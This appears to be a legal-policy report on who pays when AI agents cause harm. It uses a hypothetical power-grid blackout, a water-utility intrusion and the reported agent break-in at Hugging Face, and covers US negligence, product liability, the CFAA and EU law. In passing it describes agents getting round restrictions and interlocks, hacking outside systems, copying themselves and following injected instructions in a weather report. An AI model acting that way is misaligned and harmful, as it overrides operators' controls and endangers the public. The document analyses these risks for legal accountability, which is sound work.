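Another worry is that jurors will assign a little fault to a blameless but rich defendant so that the victim gets paid. Nguyen and colleagues tested for this by explaining the liability rules to some participants and showing them how the damages changed as they adjusted the percentages of fault. After participants learned of a rule with a legal threshold, only 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. This is reassuring, but the participants did not know what any party could afford, and jurors in a case against a famous AI company would have a fair idea.

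The study recommends joint and several liability for companies and people who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Nevada and Oregon generally make careless defendants pay only their own shares of the damages, but both states already make comparable exceptions for hazardous substances. The exception for AI would not help a victim if the jury shifted the AI's share of the blame to them, because that share is deducted from the damages before anyone pays.

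### Channelling everything to the developer

Channelling places all liability for a type of accident on one named party. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would make developers of the most capable models strictly and exclusively liable to third parties for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to insure it. Victims would know whom to sue, companies would spend less suing one another, and insurers would not have to cover the same accident under several companies' policies.

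The case for making the developer pay is based on the autonomy of AI systems. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer controls the design and the user controls what the machine does from moment to moment. Buiten and colleagues argue that autonomous systems shift this moment-to-moment control towards the manufacturer too, so accidents depend less on the user's care. Trout draws on this work to argue that the operator's role shrinks further as the developer's information advantage grows. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) offers some practical support, finding that certain safeguards, such as stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data, work more reliably in the model than in every product built on it.

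The argument is sound for decisions inside the model but weaker for access, because a utility that cannot predict an agent's next command can still decide which switches the agent may operate. That decision matters more as agents become more autonomous. In the grid example, exclusive developer liability costs $2.5 million a year more than the best outcome, because nobody installs the interlock. That figure probably overstates the problem, since a real utility would lose its own equipment and revenue in a blackout and must also satisfy a regulator.

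Misaligned behaviour could change the calculation, because the interlock would prevent less harm if an agent could get round it. Once the developer has fixed the model, the interlock is worth its $0.5 million cost only if it prevents more than about 8 per cent of the remaining $6 million in harm. Below that figure, only the developer's spending is worthwhile, and it makes sense to channel all liability to the developer. The case for channelling therefore depends less on the agent's autonomy than on whether the operator's safety devices still work against it.

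Nuclear law, which Trout uses as a template, places the cost of an accident mainly on the plant's operator, not the reactor's designer. A developer that hosts its AI model resembles a plant operator in one respect, because it keeps running the dangerous system after the sale. A developer that only licenses its model to a utility is more like the reactor's designer.

### Making the operator pay for the access it granted

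The opposite rule would make the infrastructure operator liable first for harm caused by any system it connected, and leave it to recover the money from its suppliers. Victims can identify their utility or hospital more easily than a model's developer. The operator also knows what it is connecting the agent to, whereas a developer may not know that a customer's customer has attached its general-purpose model to a substation. In the grid example, the operator's precaution costs half as much as the other one and prevents more harm.

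Buiten and colleagues accept that operators who choose to delegate decisions to AI should bear some liability, but they warn that fault may be hard to establish where the operator could not have anticipated what the system did. Strict liability would remove that difficulty but could lead to more accidents. If an AI agent balances the grid more safely than people do, a utility that must pay for every AI accident might still keep people in the job. This risk is smaller if the utility is equally liable for its staff's mistakes.

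Li and colleagues favour strict liability for developers and for companies that provide continuous background services, such as data feeds and cloud computing. Organisations that decide when and how to use a system would be liable only for carelessness, unless they have substantial control over it and their conduct could do severe damage. A grid operator easily meets the severity condition, but whether it has substantial control depends on the installation. The operator stays in charge if an AI agent only recommends switching operations to an engineer, but may not if the agent carries them out itself in milliseconds.

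They also criticise European policymakers for looking for one appropriate party to bear the loss, when "there need not be a single appropriate party". The grid example supports this criticism. Lior made much the same point about American law, telling Axios that leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies which host and deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

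### How contracts move the cost

Companies can shift much of this liability between themselves by contract. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's liability to a third party.

Anthropic's commercial terms, as the document-tracking site ConductAtlas quotes them, limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits, with some exceptions. OpenAI's business terms of May 2026 exclude indirect and consequential damages and cap liability, though the cap has exceptions that include gross negligence and wilful misconduct (ConductAtlas, 2026). Such terms are common in business software, but a large utility might negotiate better ones.

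Suppose the integrator in the blackout had paid its developer $3 million over the previous year, under a contract that capped the developer's liability at 12 months' fees, and no exception applied. The utility sues the integrator for $60 million over ruined equipment and wins. The integrator can recover at most $3 million from the developer, even if the flaw was entirely in the model. The integrator must pay the other $57 million itself, and the utility bears whatever the integrator can't pay. Under its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI indemnifies customers who build on its models against some claims, including claims that the output infringes intellectual property, but this would do little to cover losses from a blackout.

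These terms don't bind the families of the twelve people who died, so the families can still sue the developer. If the integrator had promised the developer an indemnity, however, the developer could pass the cost of those claims on to the integrator, and would have less reason to pay for the $1 million fix. But a small integrator might not have the money, and the developer would then have to pay.

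Arnold expected promises to indemnify developers to become common because customers want the most advanced systems badly enough to accept poor terms from the few companies that make them. He therefore proposed that Congress limit how far powerful developers can shift liability away from themselves by demanding indemnities, while leaving them free to take on liability by indemnifying their users.

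A complete ban on indemnities could remove a useful incentive. If a utility refuses to install an interlock, the developer can reasonably insist that the utility cover the resulting claims, and that demand may lead the utility to install it. A narrower limit would keep this incentive by allowing indemnities for the customer's own carelessness, while stopping developers from passing on the cost of theirs.

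### Open-weight models

When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download and run its trained parameters, or weights, and the developer loses much of the control on which the case for its liability depends. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that nobody can monitor such models centrally or recall them, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of them to disable their safeguards. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards accidentally, because training on ordinary, harmless data can wear them down, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

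Repairs are also less effective, because each user decides whether to install them. Suppose the $10 million of expected loss is spread evenly over many utilities that run the same open model, all with interlocks. The developer's fix saves $2 million if every utility installs it and $1 million if half do. If fewer than half install it, the fix costs more than the losses it prevents, and it would be better to press the remaining utilities to update.

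This points towards liability for whoever last changed the model or chose to connect it to infrastructure. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise identifies the deployers of modified models as one of the places where legal responsibility attaches most concretely. It also notes that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards from closed models when their developers offer it as a service. Those developers can at least inspect the training data and cut a customer off.

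The developer of an open model still chose to release it, which nobody else could do, and could test beforehand how easily others might remove the safeguards. Arnold suggested that Congress consider strict liability for harm from malicious use of stolen or openly released weights, noting that if the rule covered only theft, a developer could escape liability by publishing its weights. To protect small open-source projects, Arnold suggested a safe harbour or limiting the rule to the largest developers. Under either option, victims could go uncompensated when a small fine-tuner with no money makes a large company's model dangerous.

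### When the victim chose neither the system nor its maker

When access is unauthorised, the infrastructure operator has not selected the agent, granted it permissions or agreed to anybody's terms, so the argument for making operators pay for access they granted does not apply. The operator still has the ordinary duty to keep its systems reasonably secure, and a jury may reduce the damages the operator recovers if the operator neglected that duty.

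The cheapest-avoider test mostly favours the victim, because one agent can attack any of thousands of organisations. If containing the agent costs its developer $5 million a year, and equivalent protection costs 10,000 organisations $10,000 each, containment is $95 million cheaper. These figures are invented, and they overstate the saving somewhat, because organisations need protection against human hackers anyway. But victims can't prevent some attacks at any reasonable price. The Associated Press reported that the agents that broke into Hugging Face used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

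California takes the same side in its lawsuit over that attack. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the attorney general compared AI to cars and toys, which nobody may build or test without proper safeguards if they can hurt people. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so the court will not have to choose between a developer and its customers.

Deciding who should pay is harder when a customer's AI agent breaks into an infrastructure system. Arnold recommended holding developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure, and for harm from agents that pursue their own goals, copy themselves out of their systems or alter themselves. In his view, "the model did it" should never be a defence. Under this rule, a water utility whose pumps crashed in such an attack would not have to prove who had been careless, and the developer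 and deployer would argue afterwards over how much each should pay.

The user's liability depends on what they told the agent to do. Someone who tells an agent to break into a bank is a wrongdoer, and existing law may treat that deliberate act, rather than the developer's conduct, as the legal cause of the harm. Arnold wanted the developer to remain liable in such cases, because the developer could have prevented the misuse and the criminal usually cannot pay. If the user only told the agent to make money and it broke into a bank, the user has done much less wrong and had little ability to foresee or stop a burglary that takes seconds. It would make little sense for that user to pay more than the companies that built and supplied the agent.

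The victim of an agent running on an open-weight model may have no one to sue. If investigators cannot find out who launched the agent, the only company they can name may be the model's developer, which may have released the weights years earlier and never known that the agent existed.

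## What must a victim prove under American law?

The families of the twelve people who died in the hypothetical blackout would probably sue the utility, the integrator and the developer together. They could bring several kinds of claim, each requiring different proof. A second case extends the earlier water utility example, in which nobody granted the agent access. A bank's agent misreads an address while testing the bank's own network, and its probes ruin $2 million worth of the utility's pumps.

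### Negligence

A negligence claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates.

Duty is usually the easiest element to prove when someone has died or lost property, but claims against power companies are sometimes an exception. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court held that the electricity company owed no duty to a tenant who fell on a dark staircase during the city's 1977 blackout, because his landlord was the customer for that part of the building. The court wanted to limit the company's liability. In a state with the same rule, a pedestrian hurt in the hypothetical blackout might have no claim against the utility and would have to pursue the integrator or the developer.

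Courts often decide whether a defendant breached its duty by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. Judge Learned Hand wrote this comparison as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A defendant that skips a precaution is careless when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would only have made the harm less likely, P is the reduction in probability.

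Suppose a court values the deaths and ruined equipment in the blackout at $200 million, and an interlock costs $0.5 million a year. The utility was careless to go without one if it would have cut the yearly probability of such a blackout by more than 0.25 percentage points ($0.5 million divided by $200 million), which is equivalent to preventing one blackout every 400 years. Few utilities have used AI agents for long enough to know whether an interlock would do that. The water utility's claim against the bank is much easier to prove. An engineer could have given the agent a list of permitted addresses and blocked all others for perhaps $1,000. The loss was $2 million, so the precaution was worth taking if it reduced the probability of the accident by even 1 in 2,000.

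The burden of a precaution can also be hard to define. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of a hospital that buys a diagnostic model to find patterns in scans that doctors can't see. No amount of effort would let a doctor check the model's answers by eye. This problem is less serious for a power grid, because an engineer can work out what a command will do to the grid without knowing why the agent issued it. It is more serious in a claim against the developer, which cannot inspect a model line by line as it could an ordinary program. Htin warns that courts may respond by treating the accident itself as proof of carelessness.

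The opposite worry is that courts will ask too little of developers. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that when a driver hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large car. Weil expects courts to treat AI similarly, so a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The families would then need to name something specific the developer failed to do, such as run a particular test or repair a known flaw. A known flaw would be the better target because, as Htin notes, a developer can often update a model remotely, which costs far less than recalling a car.

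### Standards and warnings as evidence

Following industry custom helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee a win. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable after tugs without working radios lost their barges in a storm, even though few tugs carried radios at the time. He reasoned that an entire industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Htin would give standards more weight. If nobody could explain an AI harm, courts would presume negligence, and the developer could rebut that presumption by proving that it had followed a recognised standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. American juries may already infer carelessness from an accident, but generally only if that kind of accident rarely happens unless someone was careless. Under the proposal, the families would not have to explain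 the model's behaviour. But these standards mostly describe a process, and a company can complete every step and still release a dangerous model.

A developer's own warnings can also be evidence for either side. If the developer had disclosed in a safety report that its model sometimes got round restrictions, the families could use the report to prove that the developer knew of the danger. The developer could use the same report to argue that the utility had been warned before connecting the agent.

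Publishing less protects a developer only if it also avoids finding out about the risks, because claimants can usually obtain a company's internal records during a lawsuit. Failing to test a model is itself a form of carelessness. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) advises companies to record each decision to weaken a safeguard, including the risk assessment and the names of the people who approved it. According to the paper, such a record could help a company show that it was not reckless. But a record showing that a manager had gone ahead despite an engineer's objection would help the claimant show that the company was reckless.

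### Is misaligned behaviour foreseeable?

A defendant is normally liable only for harm that was foreseeable, and developers will often be able to say truthfully that their model's behaviour surprised them. Arnold worried in 2023 that courts would treat harm from unexpected capabilities as unforeseeable and leave victims without compensation.

That defence has become weaker, because American courts generally ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the type of harm, not the exact sequence of events. The developer in the blackout may not have predicted that the agent would take this action on this day, but it could still have expected that an agent with access to grid controls would sometimes cut off power it should have left on. The same reasoning applies if the agent was pursuing something nobody intended, since developers have published many examples of agents getting round restrictions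 to complete a task. Van der Merwe and colleagues reached a similar conclusion before the 2026 incidents. In their bank accounts example, neither the user nor the developer predicted the hacking, but the developer could arguably have foreseen it.

A claimant can't win just by describing the danger in general terms. Almost any accident is foreseeable if the danger is described as "AI systems sometimes misbehave", but a developer can't tell from that description which flaw to repair. The developer does have reason to take general precautions, such as restricting what an agent can do and having someone watch it. Claimants who rely on general warnings should therefore argue that the developer failed to take such precautions.

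Under this approach, the families also do not have to prove whether the agent malfunctioned or was misaligned, as long as the missing precaution would have stopped the command in either case. An interlock might stop it in both cases, but better training data for rare weather would help only against a malfunction.

Foreseeability still leaves judges a lot of discretion. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because liability for it seems unfair or undesirable. A judge could do so to keep a single mistake from bankrupting a useful company.

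### What breaks the chain of causation?

The claimant must first show that the harm would not have happened if the defendant had been careful. Some victims can't begin to do so. For example, people whose bank passwords were stolen with the help of AI may never learn that AI was involved, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out. The water utility could at least trace the probes to the bank's network. To make a case against the developer as well, it would need the agent's records and an expert to explain how better training or safeguards would have prevented the misreading.

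Even then, a defendant may argue that a later event broke the chain between its carelessness and the harm. Lawyers call such an event an intervening or superseding cause.

Suppose a criminal planted hidden instructions in a weather report, and the grid agent read and followed them. Many courts used to treat a deliberate crime as the sole legal cause of the harm that followed. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to excuse the first party only if it could not have foreseen the misuse. Such attacks are well known, so the integrator would struggle to argue that this one was unforeseeable. Some courts have nevertheless protected gun makers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought liability would be bad for society or hard to administer. AI developers may therefore be liable for the same kind of misuse in one state but not in another. According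 to Arnold, a court may also treat a criminal's changes to a model as breaking the chain of causation, which would particularly affect claims about open-weight models.

An operator's error is less likely to excuse the developer. Suppose the utility's controller had two seconds to review the fatal command and approved it. People who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop checking it, which is called automation bias. Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which participants followed a robot through a simulated fire and ignored a clearly marked exit, although the robot had malfunctioned earlier. A designer who relies on human approval should expect such mistakes, so a court would probably reduce the developer's share of the damages but not eliminate it. The result might be different if the controller had done something extraordinary, such as disconnecting the interlock against written instructions.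 The hospital generator's failure to start is similar to the controller's mistake, because backup equipment often fails and hospitals need it when the grid is down.

The person at the controls may still be blamed. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide.

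The third possible intervening event is the model's own unexpected act. An intervening cause is usually another person's act or a force of nature such as lightning, whereas an AI agent is something the defendants built and chose to use. Its behaviour therefore resembles a brake failure more than a crime, and a haulier that neglected its brakes cannot escape liability by blaming their failure. A developer can still argue that it took proper care or that nobody could have foreseen what happened, but the agent's autonomy does not strengthen either argument.

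### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has written part of this reasoning into law. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they "developed, modified, or used" from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the law covers everyone from the model's developer to the business that deploys it, even if that business could see little of how the model worked. In the blackout, neither the utility nor the developer could escape liability by saying that the agent had acted alone.

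A claimant suing for negligence must still prove that someone was careless, because the statute does not create strict liability. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault (the share of the blame that belongs to others).

A developer that is barred from arguing that the agent acted on its own can use the same facts to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and can call experts to testify about how unpredictable such models are. A judge could reasonably admit the testimony as evidence of what the developer should have known, and tell the jury that autonomy is not an excuse in itself. But a jury that accepts the testimony might still find for the developer.

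AB 316 may change few verdicts, since Mondaq suggests that courts would probably have rejected the autonomy defence without it. It may be more useful when jurors divide up the blame, because a defendant could hardly ask them to assign a percentage to the AI. About a third of participants in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues assigned it one. By contrast, a Texas statute that came into force on the same day emphasises intentional misconduct, so it is of little help when an agent does something nobody intended.

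### Product liability

The evidence in a product liability claim is mainly about the product, so the families would spend less time on how the developer's staff behaved. They would first have to persuade the court that the agent is a product. Van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts most often say software is not a product unless it is part of a physical object. An agent that came installed in a grid controller would therefore be more likely to count as a product than a model the utility reached over the internet.

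Courts may be moving towards a less rigid view. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her teenage son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expression within it. The ruling did not decide whether the company was liable, and it does not bind state courts. Its reasoning should still be easier to apply to infrastructure, because a command that opens a circuit breaker does not express an idea to anyone. Arnold wanted Congress to declare AI systems products, partly because courts would then focus on how safe the technology could feasibly have been.

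American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, and the maker is liable for it however careful it was. A judge would probably treat misaligned behaviour as a design defect instead, because every copy of a model is the same and courts developed the manufacturing rule for single faulty items, such as one cracked bottle in a batch. But misaligned behaviour is by definition not what the developer intended, so if the developer had published rules for its model's conduct and the agent broke them, the families could argue that the product departed from its design.

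To prove a design defect, a claimant in many states must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Some states instead let the claimant prove that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, but ordinary consumers have no clear expectations about software that balances a power grid. An alternative design is difficult to prove for an AI model because an expert would have to show that different training would have prevented the fatal command without making the agent worse at its job. The expert could test a rival model on the same data, though the rival might have flaws of its own that the test wouldn't reveal.

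A victim can much more easily propose an alternative design for the system around the model than for the model itself. The integrator could have added a separate program to check each command, or left out the tool for overriding limits. An engineer can demonstrate either change on a test grid. Design claims may therefore succeed more often against integrators than against developers, even when the original flaw was in the model, although the integrator in the blackout has the least money of the companies involved.

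The third kind of defect is a failure to warn. If the developer's tests showed that the model tended to evade limits and the developer did not tell its customers, the families could claim that a proper warning would have saved lives. They would have to show that someone would have acted on it, for example by removing the agent's permission to open breakers. A general notice that AI can make mistakes would probably not be enough if the developer knew of a specific danger.

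The water utility could not have acted on a warning, because it did not know the agent existed. It could still argue that the developer should have warned the bank to restrict the agent to a list of addresses. A bystander may bring a product liability claim without having bought the product, but the other requirements are the same.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to others. The law already addresses risks of that kind through strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. To decide whether an activity qualifies, many courts still use the six factors in the second *Restatement*, which are more detailed than the test in the third.

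| Factor | For strict liability | Against |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Agents have repeatedly broken into outside systems | The great majority of tasks end harmlessly |
| Harm likely to be serious | A failed grid or payment system could affect millions of people | No known incident has yet cut off power or water |
| Care cannot remove the risk | Developers cannot reliably predict what a model will do | Isolated networks and narrow permissions remove much of it |
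| Activity is uncommon | Only a few companies train the most capable models | Businesses everywhere use them |
| Activity is unsuited to its location | Agents work inside control rooms and hospitals | The operator chose to put them there |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | A rare disaster could outweigh years of benefits | AI is already valuable in medicine, science and business |

Weil argues that courts should treat the development of the most advanced systems like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. On this view, nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe, so a company can follow every best practice and still release a model capable of shutting down a city's power grid. A company that had to pay for harm however careful it had been might wait until safety techniques improved. A negligence rule gives it less reason to wait, because courts seldom ask whether a company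 should have engaged in the activity at all.

Arnold based his proposal for attacks against critical infrastructure on the idea that whoever creates such severe harms should bear the cost by default. Congress has already imposed strict liability for releases of hazardous chemicals. But Arnold was advising lawmakers, and a judge may well think such a large change should be left to them.

The social value of AI systems is probably the biggest obstacle to strict liability in court, and it is the basis of Ryan Calo's doubts about the idea. Weil replies that if a system's benefits exceed its risks, the developer and its customers should be willing to pay for both. This is persuasive for benefits that customers pay for, but less so for benefits that reach everyone else, such as a medical discovery that other companies are free to copy. A developer that pays for all the harm but earns only part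 of the benefit might hold back systems that would do more good than harm.

Htin prefers negligence partly because it can impose a continuing duty to monitor a system that changes after release. He also notes that tort law has tended to start with strict liability for a new technology and move towards negligence once people understand the risks and can manage them. That pattern seems to favour strict liability for now, since even the developers of the most capable models often can't explain the models' behaviour.

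Strict liability depends largely on how the court defines the activity. Running a power grid with the help of software is ordinary, so the utility would probably not be strictly liable for the blackout. The bank probably wouldn't be either, since companies routinely test their own networks. The developer would rely on the rule that strict liability usually ends when a dangerous object leaves the maker's control. That rule suits explosives better than a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls or rents and which the developer can usually shut down.

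The best candidate for strict liability may be a test that involves no customer, in which a developer removes a model's safeguards to see how well it can hack. Such testing is uncommon and obviously dangerous, and the developer controls all of it. A defendant would reply that careful isolation makes the tests safe. If so, negligence is enough, because a company whose agent escaped must have been careless somewhere. If agents escape even from well-designed isolation, the case for strict liability is much stronger.

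### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, is a criminal statute that also lets some victims sue, for instance if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. That loss can include the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring data, which a victim might not recover in a negligence suit. The CFAA therefore seems to suit a company in Hugging Face's position, which had to clean up a security breach but had no damaged equipment.

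The CFAA has little bearing on the blackout, because the utility gave the agent access to the controls. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that someone with permission to use a computer can violate the law by entering parts of it that are off limits, but not merely by misusing the parts they may enter.

In the water utility case, the agent had no permission, but intent would be difficult to prove. The statute applies to whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. The bank did not intend its agent to enter the utility's network, and the developer did not know the agent was there. After the Hugging Face attack, the legal news site Above the Law argued that the models were plainly trying to get in and that this met the statute's intent requirement. But, as with the Australian offence, a court would still have to attribute that intent to a person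 or company. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* compares the problem to a dog attack, where the law treats an owner who orders a dog to bite someone as the attacker, but finds no intent if the owner gave no such order.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a way round this. Part of the statute covers a person who intentionally gains access and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that it could be reckless to give a hacking task to a capable model with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet. They cite the case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across university and military computers in 1988 and did damage without further instructions from him. They also cite a 2021 case in which Porsche sent its cars a software update that allegedly caused unintended damage.

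The argument has a gap because this part of the statute requires intentional access, and recklessness is enough only for the damage. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to reach its customers' cars, but OpenAI was at most reckless about whether its agents would get into Hugging Face. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal prosecutors to prioritize computer crimes committed with AI, but the order cannot change what they have to prove. Victims also cannot sue under the CFAA for negligent software design, so it cannot replace an ordinary negligence claim.

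On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered in *Amazon v. Perplexity* the related question of who is accessing a website when an AI agent uses it. Perplexity makes a browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, and the user's own browser then communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store, and in March a lower court had granted an order barring the assistant.

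The Ninth Circuit lifted that order. The statute applies to "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the judges held that the assistant was "a tool, not a person". On the facts before them, the user was the one gaining access, so Amazon was unlikely to win its CFAA claim against Perplexity. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary AI users criminals. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) emphasises that the court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. The water utility and the families in the blackout could therefore still sue a developer for negligence.

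Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the ruling may offer AI developers some protection. How much may depend on the system's design. Ropes & Gray point out that the result might be different if an agent contacted other people's computers directly from its developer's servers. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ran the agents itself, so if an agent is only a tool, OpenAI was its user. A claimant could therefore use the ruling to show who gained access, but would still have to prove that OpenAI intended it, a question the ruling does not address. In the water utility case, the same reasoning suggests that the bank gained access, rather than the developer.

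Eric Goldman, a law professor, asks what the ruling means for users, since a website might now sue them instead. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, told the court that the decision created "profound uncertainty" about when operators are responsible for what their agents do, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

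Amazon then amended its lawsuit to rely more on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing in November, the trial judge indicated that a claim about what Perplexity's employees had done themselves might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had narrowed the lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Contract claims do not help the water utility, which never had an agreement with the bank or the developer, so its best route remains a negligence claim over the missing list of addresses.

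## What can a victim claim under European law?

In Europe, a family bereaved by the same blackout would not have to argue that software is a product. The European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) defines software as a product however the customer gets it, so a model that a utility reaches over the internet counts as much as one installed in a grid controller. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. Claimants must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

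The directive binds governments, which have until 9 December 2026 to turn it into national law. The new rules cover products that companies first sell or put into use from that day, while earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes a correction that made the start date one day earlier.

At least four of the 27 member states have passed laws implementing the directive: Hungary, Lithuania, Croatia and Germany. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed Lithuania as unfinished in November, but Reed Smith gives the number of the Lithuanian act and the date in June when parliament adopted it. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland had not even published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability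 Directive* (2026). A directive does not by itself give one private party a claim against another, so victims in a late state would have to sue the state for the delay or rely on its old law, which judges must read in line with the directive as far as the wording allows.

Britain, which has left the EU, is still considering whether software and AI should count as products. Its Law Commission proposed in October that they should, and expects to report in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

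### Who counts as a manufacturer

Anyone who develops a product, has someone else make it, or puts their own name on it is a manufacturer. In the blackout, both the integrator, which built the agent, and the developer, whose model is a component of it, are manufacturers. They are jointly and severally liable. If the developer is American, the victim may also sue the company that imported the product into the EU or the developer's authorised representative there. Contracts cannot limit what the victim recovers, so a liability cap like the one in the integrator's contract would affect only how the companies later divide the compensation between them. Member states may not set a ceiling either, so a government that adopted Trout's capped liability for developers could not apply the cap to these claims.

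The developer has a defence that the integrator lacks. As a component maker, it is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the integrator's instructions. The developer could point to the tool for overriding limits, which the integrator chose to add, but that argument would be much less convincing if the model itself tended to evade limits.

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into use, becomes a manufacturer too. Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the risk or changes the hazard. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* points out that training an AI system on a company's own data could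 qualify. A utility that fine-tuned the grid agent on its own switching records might therefore be liable as a manufacturer. It could avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part it had not affected, but fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, and an expert would struggle to show which parts it had not affected. If the developer sold the fine-tuning as a service, it authorised the change, so the modified model would arguably still be under the developer's control.

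The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It still covers software that a company gives away in the course of business. A university that published an open-weight model could probably rely on the exemption, but a large developer that released one to attract customers to its paid services would find that harder. An integrator that built either model into a commercial product would be liable for the model's flaws.

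Unlike American product liability, the European rules also cover products that a company makes for its own use, starting from their first commercial use in the EU. A utility that built its own grid agent would therefore be a manufacturer. It is less clear whether a developer's internal safety test is a commercial use, and a test on computers in California may not be a use in the EU.

### Defects in systems that learn

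A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, even if it carries a warning. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, its security against hackers, and its ability to keep learning after the sale.

The directive's preamble, which guides judges in interpreting the rules, adds that a manufacturer remains liable if it "designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. This gives victims a considerable advantage over those suing under American negligence law, where a developer can argue that it could not have foreseen what the agent did. In Europe, that argument does little to disprove a defect, so victims should find it nearly as easy to base a claim on misaligned behaviour as on an ordinary bug.

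Under the directive, manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, that is still within their control. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, so the developer of a hosted model will rarely be able to use the defence. The directive does not require anyone to issue updates, though, and a manufacturer that supplied a security fix is not liable for harm caused by the owner's failure to install it.

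Developers are most likely to try the state-of-knowledge defence, under which a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect. The defence fails if anyone could have discovered the defect, even if nobody could have explained it, so few developers could now use it for an agent's tendency to get round restrictions. It might still work for a failure that no known test would have triggered. The result could also depend on the country. According to Reed Smith, Finland does not allow this defence, while Germany keeps it for nearly everything except genetic engineering.

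### Disclosure and presumptions

In many European countries, claimants have had much less access to a company's internal records than they would in American courts. Under the European Union's directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can restrict who sees trade secrets. Defendants may also have to compile new documents from their data in a form that is easy to understand, which would help families who would otherwise have to interpret months of raw logs from an AI agent on the power grid.

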